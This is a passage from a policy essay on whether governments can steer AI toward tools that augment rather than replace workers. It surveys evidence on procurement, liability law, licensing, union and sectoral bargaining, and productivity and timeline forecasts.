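The effect on employment is clearer. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* compares industries by how much they used the kinds of tools that computers later controlled. Between 1970 and 2010, the more exposed industries became more productive and employed fewer production workers. Union members were protected from the losses, and some other workers moved to factories that didn't work with metal or went back to school. It is not known how many of the lost jobs record-playback would have saved.

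This case is a partial counterexample to Noah Smith's complaint that supporters of steering have no example of a government pushing inventors toward a different technology for workers' benefit. The Air Force pushed inventors toward a technology that private buyers would not yet pay for, but it did so to make better aircraft, and machinists' jobs were not among its aims.

### What a government contract does for a company now

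The best modern evidence that government purchasing changes what AI companies build comes from Chinese police contracts. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) studied companies that make facial recognition software. A company that wins a police contract usually gets access to police data as well as payment. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system that could store and analyze at least 30 million images of faces. The company can use this data, or software trained on it, to build other products, such as a system that tracks customers' movements around a shop.

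Companies that win contracts tend to be stronger to begin with, so Beraja and colleagues compared winners with one another. They counted a contract as rich in data if the local government had bought more surveillance cameras per person than the median. They tracked each company's software releases before and after its first police contract, and the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Over the next three years, the companies with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20.2% over their earlier level. They also released 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 51.9%.

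Serving the government could have left these companies with fewer engineers for commercial work, but the data they received more than made up for that. The result held when Beraja and colleagues counted only major releases and when they accounted for the size of the contracts and the companies' earlier funding. They counted products but did not measure how those products affected jobs.

The finding is both encouraging and worrying for supporters of steering. A government can start a line of commercial AI products without paying for them directly, but in this case the products were for surveillance, which Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson consider close to the opposite of pro-worker. Governments also hold unusually good data on health care and education, which they could share, under privacy safeguards, with companies that build tools for nurses or teachers. But if what companies learn from one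 product carries over to others as easily as it did in China, the same data would also help them build software that replaces nurses.

The US Air Force's grant program for small companies offers evidence on how to buy. For years the program asked for specific inventions, such as a durable coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 it also held open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) compared companies that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost, as Howell had done with energy grants. Their main sample covers 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such a grant.

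| Outcome | Average in the sample | Effect of winning an open competition | Effect of winning a specified one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later military contract outside the program | About 17% | +11.4 percentage points | No positive effect |
| Later venture capital | About 7% | +12 points | No positive effect |
| A patent | About 11% | +8.9 points | No positive effect |

Winning a specified competition did make a company more likely to win more grants from the same program, which suggests that some firms had come to depend on them. Open competitions attracted younger companies, but that doesn't seem to be the main reason they worked. They also helped companies that had previously applied to specified competitions, and specified topics produced more patents when they were worded more loosely. Howell and colleagues think companies knew of useful technologies that the Air Force didn't know to ask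 for. A small grant let companies show investors that a very large customer was interested.

This leaves room for steering, even though steering means asking for something in particular, because the Air Force kept some control over direction. Its evaluators still chose proposals that the Air Force might use, and only later contracts brought large sums. A health agency could do the same by naming a problem, such as letting nurses in rural clinics treat patients they now send to a distant hospital, and leaving the design to companies. The evaluators would then have to judge whether a proposal helped nurses, which is harder than judging whether it helped pilots. The outcomes that Howell and colleagues measured would not reveal a mistake, since a tool that replaced nurses could also earn patents and attract investors.

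### How far three billion dollars goes

Federal funding for AI research, close to $3 billion a year as of 2024, has much less influence than Air Force funding had in the 1950s, when almost nobody else was paying for numerical control. Private companies now spend far more on AI than the government does, and they employ most of the people who know how to build it. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, industry hired close to 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Redirecting the whole federal AI research budget would have little direct effect on which models the largest companies train.

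Public money could still matter for products that use those models, since the products cost much less to develop than the models do. A tenth of the federal AI budget, $300 million, would pay for fifty grants like the one in the nursing example. If one in four succeeded, that would produce about a dozen working tools. The rest of the industry could copy anything the government required the grant recipients to publish.

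Acemoglu and his co-authors also favor public funding for research on why some combinations of people and AI do better than others, which designers can't yet predict. Markets tend to neglect this kind of research because a company that found the answer would have a reason to keep it secret. The findings could also show employers which workers add nothing, but without the research, developers would be guessing about how to make the other workers more useful.

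The government spends much more on purchases than on AI research. Government health insurance programs, mainly Medicare and Medicaid, paid out $2.1 trillion in 2023. One percent of that is $21 billion, about seven times the annual federal budget for AI research. Public budgets also cover nearly all spending on schools and 39% of spending on higher education. If public money can steer AI anywhere in the United States, it is probably in health care and education.

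### What the payer could require

Public money has changed the technology in hospitals and schools before. A 2009 law spread electronic health records in hospitals, and a program that has subsidized internet connections since the 1990s helped put Wi-Fi in 95% of public school classrooms by 2021. Both cases show that a government can spread a technology quickly when it pays much of the bill.

The 2009 law's payments for electronic health records are weaker evidence that public money can make the technology good for workers. A hospital could collect the money whether or not the records made nurses' work easier, and doctors have complained for years about the hours they spend typing into them. Future payments could depend on things the law left out, such as how much time clinicians spend on the software and whether they can overrule it.

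Payment rules also affect who does the work. Suppose a public insurer pays a clinic $100 for a visit that costs the clinic $80 if a doctor handles it, $60 if a nurse practitioner handles it with an AI tool, and $10 if the AI works alone.

| What the insurer pays for | Clinic's profit with a doctor | With a nurse practitioner and AI | With AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to a doctor | $20 | −$60 | −$10 |
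| Visits to any qualified clinician | $20 | $40 | −$10 |
| Visits of any kind | $20 | $40 | $90 |

Under the rule in the top row, no clinic would buy the tool, and no company would develop it. The middle rule creates a market for the tool, and is close to the proposal by Acemoglu and his co-authors that Medicare and Medicaid pay for care by nurse practitioners and others who use AI. The bottom rule creates a market for AI that replaces both professions.

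The middle rule doesn't require anyone to judge whether software augments or replaces people, because the insurer only checks that a clinician treated the patient. But it doesn't stop the clinic from giving the nurse practitioner more patients and less time with each. It would also shift work away from doctors, who have resisted such changes before, and it would cost the insurer money. If the AI alone were good enough, the insurer could offer $20 a visit instead of $100, and a government short of funds would find it hard to turn down the savings. A public payer wants to save money too, so it won't necessarily favor workers more than a private company does.

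The government has more direct control in public schools, which buy their own software. A school district could require in the contract that a teaching assistant program report to the teacher, not the principal, or that teachers decide how to use the time the program saves. But the district would then have to follow its own terms. In medicine, the government mostly pays for care that other organizations provide, so it would have to attach its conditions to the fees.

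Prizes are another option for tools that don't exist yet. Acemoglu and his co-authors propose competitions like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which has set a goal and rewarded whoever met it best. A prize for classroom AI could reward the program whose pupils learned most when a teacher used it. As with benchmarks for teams of people and AI, the judges would also have to score how much more pupils learned than with the program alone, but then a developer could win by making the program worse on its own. To prevent this, the judges would need to set a minimum standard for the class's results and reward the teacher's contribution only above it. They would also have to run the trials in real classrooms, which takes at least a school year. By then the developers would probably have replaced the model inside the winning program.

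## Liability, licensing and bargaining rules that keep people in the work

Government purchasing works best in publicly funded fields. Liability, licensing and bargaining rules reach the rest of the economy and cost the government little. Acemoglu and colleagues include looser licensing and a stronger worker voice among their nine proposals.

### Who pays when the machine is wrong

Suppose a clinic is choosing how to read scans, and each wrong reading does a patient $10,000 of harm on average. AI alone costs $10 per scan and misreads 1% of them, so the expected harm is $100 per scan. Having a clinician use the AI and check its work raises the cost to $60 per scan and lowers the error rate to 0.4%. The clinic could also pay someone $5 per scan to sign whatever the AI produces, which would not change the error rate.

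| | Cost of the work | Expected harm | Clinic's cost if it pays for every error | Clinic's cost if nobody pays for errors by AI alone | Clinic's cost if a clinician must sign and patients recover only 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | $10 | $100 | $110 | $10 | Not allowed |
| Clinician using AI | $60 | $40 | $100 | $100 | $72 |
| Clinician who only signs | $15 | $100 | $115 | $115 | $45 |

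If a clinic pays for every error, its cheapest option is to have a clinician check the AI's work, which is also the best option once harm to patients is counted. If patients can sue clinicians but nobody is liable when AI works alone, the clinic drops the clinician, and developers have little reason to build tools for clinicians.

The last column shows how requiring human approval can go wrong. An individual clinician may have limited insurance, so patients recover only part of what they lost, and the clinic does best by hiring someone to sign without looking. Patients are no safer than with AI alone, and the signer takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A signer who understood the risk would ask for more money, but a junior employee may have little choice but to accept.

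Liability rules keep people in work only where their judgment prevents harm worth more than the extra cost of employing them. The clinician in this example prevents $60 of harm for an extra $50. If the AI's error rate fell from 1% to below 0.9% and hers stayed the same, she would prevent less than $50 of harm, and a clinic that paid for every error would let her go.

### What lawsuits have done to invention

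Critics commonly complain that liability deters inventors. The best evidence on this comes from medical devices, where the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have studied several changes in legal risk.

In one model of malpractice law, a doctor weighs a device's benefit to the patient against the chance that using it will lead to a dispute. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Device | Benefit | Chance of a bad outcome | Value to the doctor if a bad outcome costs 100 | Value if it costs 20 |
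|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60 | 20% | 40 | 56 |
| New and safer | 55 | 5% | 50 | 54 |
| New and more powerful | 75 | 40% | 35 | 67 |

Doctors buy safer devices when lawsuits are expensive. If a law limits damages, they buy more powerful devices instead, and the safer ones lose their market. Limiting damages could therefore raise or lower total invention.

Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, studied American states that capped payments for pain and suffering between 1985 and 2005. Patents on medical instruments fell by about 14% where caps were in force, mostly after five years. The decline was much larger in surgery and orthopedics, where patients sue often, than in dentistry or optics. Much of the decline came from inventors in the same state, including practicing doctors. Holding doctors liable for errors had created a market for tools that helped prevent them,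 which is close to what supporters of steering AI want. However, Galasso and Luo did not sort the patents by their effect on jobs, and a safer instrument can also need fewer people to operate it.

Liability can also reduce invention when it falls on the wrong company. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had sold it the raw material. Large suppliers began refusing to sell to any implant maker, because these customers bought little and carried large legal risks. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found that implant patents fell by 36% relative to those on other medical devices, even excluding the jaw and breast implants at the center of the lawsuits. They put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. Congress exempted suppliers of materials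 in 1998, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

This is the more worrying precedent for AI. A start-up that builds a diagnostic tool for nurses will probably run it on a large company's model. If patients could sue that company for the start-up's mistakes, it might do as DuPont's peers did and keep its model out of medicine. Tools for small professions would disappear first, because they bring in the least revenue for the risk.

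Lawsuits against the manufacturer do more limited damage. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. While a company was in court over one kind of product, it was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product of that kind. For rivals in the same niche, the drop was about half as large. The companies' other products did not suffer, applications recovered after the cases ended, and research did not slow. During the lawsuits, research shifted toward safety, and the devices that followed had fewer reported deaths and injuries. The evidence on deaths and injuries is weaker than the other findings, because nobody recorded how often doctors used each device.

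Fear of harm can have the same effect without a lawsuit. After newspapers reported in 2009 that CT scanners had given patients too much radiation, companies invented more ways to limit the dose and released more new products, as Galasso and Luo found in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*.

*The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) adds some direct evidence on patients, finding signs that hospital safety got worse after states capped malpractice damages. So of all the rules in this section, plain liability for harm has the best evidence that it improves safety and redirects invention, but its effect on employment is unknown.

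### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts will presume a defect if the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence. They can also presume one if a defect is likely but the technology is too complex for the injured person to prove it. Manufacturers are also liable for failing to provide safety updates for software they still control, and a hospital that develops a system for its own use counts as a manufacturer.

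One provision relevant to the crumple zone bars a company from reducing what it owes a patient because a third party, such as a doctor, should have caught the mistake, although the company may be able to recover some of the money from the doctor afterward. An AI company therefore has a reason to build a tool that experts can really check, since the company pays for the errors they miss.

But the directive covers only death and injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. A botched tax return or a wrongly refused insurance claim usually costs people only money, as do mistakes in most of the office work that AI is taking over. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a firm selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money, and that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes. The directive therefore gives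 companies a reason to keep people in medicine and transport, but hardly any to keep them in accounting or claims processing.

The directive also makes the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product, unless the fault lies in the finished product's design or in the instructions the component maker received. That exception protects an AI developer when a start-up has used its model badly, but not when the model itself is defective.

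National parliaments have to put the directive into their own law, and progress has been uneven. The German parliament did so in October, according to a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). As of December 4, Austria's government had not yet sent parliament a bill, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have filled part of the gap by making it easier to sue companies for careless conduct, including companies that merely used AI. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 to simplify regulation. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for a new law, while the center-right replied that the existing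 AI Act was enough.

In the United States, states set most liability law. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. In the Senate, a 2025 bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley would let people sue AI developers under product liability rules, while a bill from Cynthia Lummis would shield developers from lawsuits over tools used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals if they published enough information about how their systems work. Because the shield would cover only tools for professionals, the Lummis bill would make those tools cheaper to develop than AI that replaces professionals. It would also leave professionals to pay for the tools' mistakes.

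### Reserving decisions for people

Some laws require a person outright instead of relying on incentives. In 2025, Illinois prohibited AI from conducting therapy or making treatment decisions, though therapists may use it for paperwork. California requires a doctor or other qualified clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. The Federal Railroad Administration adopted a rule in 2024 requiring at least two crew members on most trains. California's legislature twice passed bills requiring a trained person aboard heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024.

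A rule on crew size keeps jobs almost by definition, as long as the trains keep running. The evidence that it improves safety is weaker. When the railroad agency first proposed such a rule in 2016, it said it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe than larger ones. The therapy law is too new to judge, and it may leave people who can't afford a therapist without any help.

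Rules that require a person to approve an AI's decision have the worst record. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. They tend to defer to the algorithm or overrule it in the wrong cases. Approval requirements would be more useful if they included a minimum time per case or checks on how often the reviewer catches planted errors. Without these, an insurer can meet the California rule by having a doctor click through hundreds of refusals a day.

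### Licensing as a shield and as a wall

Licensing is the simplest way to protect experts from AI. If only a doctor may prescribe a drug, software companies have to sell to doctors. But the same rule stops a nurse from doing work she could now do well with excellent software.

Some American states have already relaxed their licensing rules. The economist Morris Kleiner and three colleagues compared states that let nurse practitioners prescribe controlled drugs with states that let only doctors do so. The stricter rules went with higher pay for doctors and lower pay and shorter hours for nurse practitioners. They also raised the price of a routine child checkup by 3% to 16%, and made no visible difference to infant deaths or malpractice premiums.

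That favors loosening the rules for people, as Acemoglu and his co-authors suggest, but gives less support for loosening them for machines. Utah began a trial in January 2026 in which software from Doctronic renews some prescriptions with no doctor involved. As with an insurer's payment rules, opening the work to any qualified clinician helps nurses, while opening it to software as well may leave them out. High pay in a licensed job also makes replacing workers more profitable once the license no longer prevents it, so the order of reforms matters a good deal to nurses.

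### What union contracts have won

The contract that ended the Hollywood writers' 148-day strike in 2023 lets writers use AI if the studio agrees, but studios can't force them to. It also prevents studios from treating AI output as source material. Otherwise, a studio could have generated a bad script and paid a writer the lower rate for a rewrite. The clause removed that saving without requiring anyone to decide which software counts as augmenting.

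A contract can govern how a studio uses AI on a show but not how many shows it makes, so the writers' agreement could not protect the number of jobs. The writers' union counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the season before, mostly because the strike interrupted work and studios were ordering fewer series after the streaming boom.

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in 2024 and won a six-year contract with raises of 62%. It rules out fully automated equipment and lets ports bring in semi-automated cranes only if they also add workers. In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union had instead accepted new machinery in return for a fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. That deal let productivity rise and shared the gain, although established members benefited most. The 2024 deal keeps more people on the docks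 at shippers' expense. Its raises also give ports more reason to automate when the contract runs out, since higher wages tend to encourage the invention of machines that replace people.

Unions in other industries have also won limits on AI surveillance and protection against displacement, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*. But only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* urges unions to organize where exposure to AI is highest and membership lowest, among workers few of whom have a union contract to protect them.

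### Worker representation in Germany

German law gives employees a say in company decisions without having to strike. Employees elect works councils, which must agree before an employer installs technology that can monitor staff. Since 2021, the councils have also been able to call in an outside expert on AI. Larger companies also have employee representatives on their boards.

Giving workers board seats seems to change little. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 reform that ended the requirement for worker directors in new stock corporations but kept it for slightly older ones. Worker directors had no effect on wages or the labor share, and if anything the companies that had them invested more in equipment. These results count against both the fear that worker representation scares off investment and the hope that it raises pay.

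Works councils may have more influence on the choice of technology. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found that German workplaces with a council had less digital technology overall, but that councils seemed to encourage it where many employees did physically demanding work. Successful steering would look similar, with workers welcoming machines for the work that wears them out. But the finding is a correlation from a single survey year, and firms with councils differ from others in many ways.

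### Bargaining for a whole industry

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms can't trust one another's promises to limit automation, and a union that bargains with one employer can't bind that employer's rivals. Sectoral bargaining, in which unions and employers set common standards for an entire industry, would replace those promises with an enforceable contract. But the contract could set the limit on automation too low, because the negotiators would not know the best rate any more than a government would.

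American labor law makes such bargaining hard because it is built around single workplaces and mostly prevents states from writing their own rules. In November 2026 the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposed that Congress lift this restriction on states for multi-employer bargaining over AI. It also recommended industry standard boards, which usually bring together workers, employers and public officials to set minimum terms for everyone in an industry. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* had argued in October that high union membership is sometimes not enough without sectoral bargaining.

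States can already act for workers whom federal law leaves out. Block and Sachs (2026), in *Why States Are the Key to the Modern Labor Movement*, point to Massachusetts, where 70,000 ride-hailing drivers won a union in the spring. The drivers will be a hard test of this approach, because driverless taxis threaten their whole occupation and a contract with today's companies would not necessarily cover a new one that employs no drivers. A standards board could write rules for such a company, but it would be deciding which technology to allow and would face all the difficulties that critics of steering describe.

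Legislators have shown more interest in promoting AI than in rules that keep people in the work. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used a language model, checked against human coders, to classify 5,317 speeches about AI and work in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% involved investment and faster adoption, 21.8% regulation or restriction (including worker voice and robot taxes), 20.6% training, and 2.3% compensation for people who lose out. Only the radical left mainly wanted restrictions. Radical-right parties, which many workers exposed to automation vote for, talked about AI much as conservatives did, and governing parties were keener on adoption than the opposition. Politicians can favor investment in AI without caring what kind it is, so the 55.2% does not measure support for steering. Some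 economists would rather leave the technology unsteered and redistribute the income, but speakers in these parliaments rarely proposed compensation.

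## What steering could change in wages and growth as AI improves

How much any of these policies could help workers depends on how much work AI takes over and how soon. Economists disagree widely about both. Their estimates of the productivity gain from AI differ more than tenfold, although many use nearly the same formula.

### A modest estimate from 2024

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu reasoned that the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of work that AI affects multiplied by the saving on that work. AI could affect tasks worth 20% of GDP. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these tasks and would save 27% of the labor cost, which makes up 53.5% of the value of such tasks:

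0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

This is a gain of 0.66% over ten years in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. GDP would rise by 1.1% to 1.6%, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares these assumptions with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who wrote in the same year, and with those in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). That Anthropic paper describes three possible paths to 2030.

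| Estimate | Work AI can affect | Part of that work AI takes on | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 0.66% in ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 6.8% in ten years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.7% in six years |
| Same, substantial | 30% | 40% | 3.1% in six years |
| Same, extreme | 50% | 60% | 13.4% in six years |

Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate. In June 2026 he put the gain at about 0.55% over a decade and expected firms to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. In his July essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, he wrote that AI's gains had not yet appeared in productivity statistics. But the inputs to his formula came from studies of tools available by early 2024, and newer tools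 can do much more. The formula also counts only savings on work that people already do, so it leaves out the value of any new tasks that steering might create.

The best evidence for his caution comes from programming, where AI has advanced furthest. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Such a gap can arise when AI speeds up only part of the work. If writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while design, review and testing take as long as before, the whole job takes 77% of the old time, which allows 30% more releases. The remaining human work becomes more valuable while it limits how fast software is released, but only until AI can do the review and testing too.

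### When machines can do nearly all work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models what happens if that process runs to the end. In the model, AI can do any kind of work given enough computing power, which keeps growing. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which does not. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them.

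People can still earn a wage, because computing power is scarce and hiring a worker frees some of it for other uses. But no employer will pay a worker more than it costs to run a machine that does the same job. If it takes 100 units of computing power to replace an economy's 100 workers, and each unit produces $50,000 of output a year, those workers can earn at most $5 million a year in total.

| Units of computing power | Output | Pay per worker | Labor share |
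|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 900 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |

Pay stays the same while the economy grows fiftyfold. If AI also does the research, output grows faster than computing power, at a rate of

growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With β at 2 and computing power growing by 20% a year, output grows by 30% a year.

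Restrepo finds that total wages end up no lower than before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This argument assumes the workers need only their own labor. Real workers also need land, energy and machines, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. As long as investment keeps pace with automation, the remaining human work becomes scarcer and wages rise. If there is a limit to how complex human work can be, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment. Anthropic summarizes one scenario as output doubling while wages collapse.

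In these models, steering can change how wages adjust as AI improves, but not who receives most of the income in the end. According to Restrepo, if computing power limits AI, firms automate one task at a time and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut a group's pay, while workers whose skills machines still lack earn large temporary premiums. A government could try to spread out these shocks by directing research away from occupations that have just suffered one. To change who receives the income, Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out its returns.

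### How far away is that world?

The plan in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* depends on this world being distant. In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues defended that premise mainly with examples of AI's unreliability, such as an AI-run vending machine that gave away PlayStations. Acemoglu told Fortune in June that huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", which he did not expect soon.

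The evidence since then points the other way. On November 5, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its contributors expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

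Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects full automation to take longer. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate and put the chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20%.

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Acemoglu's main complaint about AI studies is that they concentrate on such tasks. The AI Futures Project's forecast relies heavily on an estimate of the speed-up at a single company. Hardware could also slow progress. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10²¹ operations per second for the world's computing capacity and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain, which implies that the world's computers could imitate between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. However, the capacity figure dates from 2023, and AI doesn't have to imitate a brain to do a job. These limits leave room for doubt about 2027, but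 a government can no longer safely plan on the essay's premise.

The profitability of tools that augment workers depends heavily on when AI can do the whole job. Suppose a company starts work in 2027 on an assistant for nurses that costs $20 million, goes on sale in 2029 and earns $6 million a year until AI can replace the nurses. The company loses $14 million if that happens in 2030 and makes $46 million if it happens in 2040. A subsidy large enough to cover the risk of the early date would be very expensive, but Erdil's median estimate leaves enough time for such a tool to earn back its cost several times over.

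### Slow laws and fast models

Governments may also find out too late which scenario they are in. Anton Korinek, now an economist at Anthropic, expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Other economic shocks could hide the early signs, and the scenarios diverge sharply only toward 2030.

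If a government waits until the end of 2027 for this evidence and spends 2028 passing a tax, the tax would take effect in January 2029. If developers then responded as slowly as American energy inventors did to fuel prices, only 17% of the full effect on invention would arrive by the end of 2029 and 31% by the end of 2030. Software companies can probably change direction faster, but in the extreme scenario AI already does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Courts and regulators are no quicker. The California lawsuit over farm machinery took about a decade, and the European Union's new liability directive covers products sold from December 2026, two years after its adoption.

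But new AI abilities spread through the economy more slowly than companies release new models. According to Acemoglu's July essay, the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers barely benefited for two decades because of takeovers, compatibility problems and a poor choice of markets. If firms take years to reorganize around AI, governments have more time to influence its adoption than its invention.

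The delay favors policies that don't name particular tasks or tools. A payroll tax cut written in 2027 would still make sense if AI moved from coding to accounting in 2029, while a grant for coding assistants might not. Public insurers can also revise their payment rules more often than legislatures rewrite tax codes.

### Most governments buy frontier AI instead of building it

A few American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models and sell or release them worldwide. If a country that accounts for 2% of a developer's sales paid 20% of the price of any AI tool that supports nurses, its hospitals would get the full discount, but the developer's worldwide return on such tools would rise by only about 0.4%. The subsidy could therefore change which tools the hospitals buy and what local companies build on top of foreign models, but it would hardly change the models themselves.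 Larger markets have more influence. The European liability rules apply to any company that sells in Europe, wherever it develops its products.

Sharing the income is also harder for a country that imports its AI. Suppose a firm in Portugal replaces a clerk who earns $50,000 with a $20,000 subscription from an American supplier. Portugal loses the taxes on the clerk's pay but can tax the $30,000 the firm saves. If the supplier has little competition and charges $45,000, Portugal can tax only $5,000. Jackson and Kanik point to work by Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton on how a foreign supplier's market power affects adoption and displaced workers' wages. An importing country has more reason than the United States to steer adoption because it can't count on taxing the supplier's profits.

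The United States and China, the two countries that could steer invention on a large scale, are competing with each other. If American developers turned away from automation while Chinese ones did not, employers elsewhere could buy the Chinese tools. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that China is ahead in bringing AI into manufacturing, robotics and commerce, though behind in language models. He would like the two governments to agree on global rules, but said the political climate makes cooperation nearly impossible.

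### Is the outcome already decided?

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, think steering is futile. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Erdil argue that nature largely fixes the order in which people discover technologies. They note that inventors often arrive at the same idea independently at about the same time, and that civilizations with no contact developed similar tools and institutions. They expect full automation to come whatever anyone prefers, because machines that do everything will be more profitable than machines that need people. In their view, a country can only choose whether to lead or follow.

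Simultaneous invention is good evidence that somebody will eventually find a useful technique, but much weaker evidence about when, or about which of several possible techniques will come first. Carmakers shifted their patents from combustion engines toward electric ones when fuel prices rose, and the US Air Force supported numerical control for years before private buyers wanted it. If Erdil's own median of 2040 is right, steering could affect 14 years of pay even if full automation is inevitable.

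Acemoglu replies that the same machine can lead to different jobs. In Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), he said that Japanese and South Korean carmakers, and to some extent German ones, redesigned jobs when they brought in robots and created many new tasks that American companies did not. This is evidence about how firms use a technology and doesn't show that they could have invented a different one. Joshua Gans, a critic of steering, gives some support to the idea that invention can be steered. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026), he points out that a person always chooses what a machine learning system should aim for.

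Competition could still push every country toward AI that replaces workers, as the Mechanize founders expect. But rivals hardly gain on a country that gives up a tenth of a percent of its output. The founders' argument therefore applies mainly to steering that reduces output enough for rivals to overtake the country, such as a ban on AI that replaces workers.

### What steering is worth at three speeds

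In the 2020 model of American taxes by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, a 10% automation tax raised the labor share by 1.9 percentage points and reduced output by about 0.1%. The table applies that 1.9-point increase to the three scenarios in Korinek and colleagues, with the size of the economy in 2030 without AI set at 100. The last column shows how much of AI's extra output the government would have to transfer to workers to match that gain.

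| Scenario for 2030 | Extra output from AI | Gain to workers from 1.9 points of labor share | Part of the extra output needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6 | 1.9 | More than all of it |
| Substantial | 8 | 2.1 | 26% |
| Extreme | 32.4 | 2.5 | 8% |

In the modest scenario, firms use AI for 4% of tasks and unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points. AI creates little new income to share, so steering could do more for workers than AI itself, and at low cost. Acemoglu expects roughly this scenario, and his policies suit it well.

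In the substantial scenario, which matches what the median American in the researchers' survey expects, cognitive employment falls by 4%. Sharing a quarter of the gains would be possible but would require large taxes, which also waste some output. Steering and sharing would both be useful. Steering may become less effective, though, because a 10% tax would change fewer decisions as AI gets cheaper.

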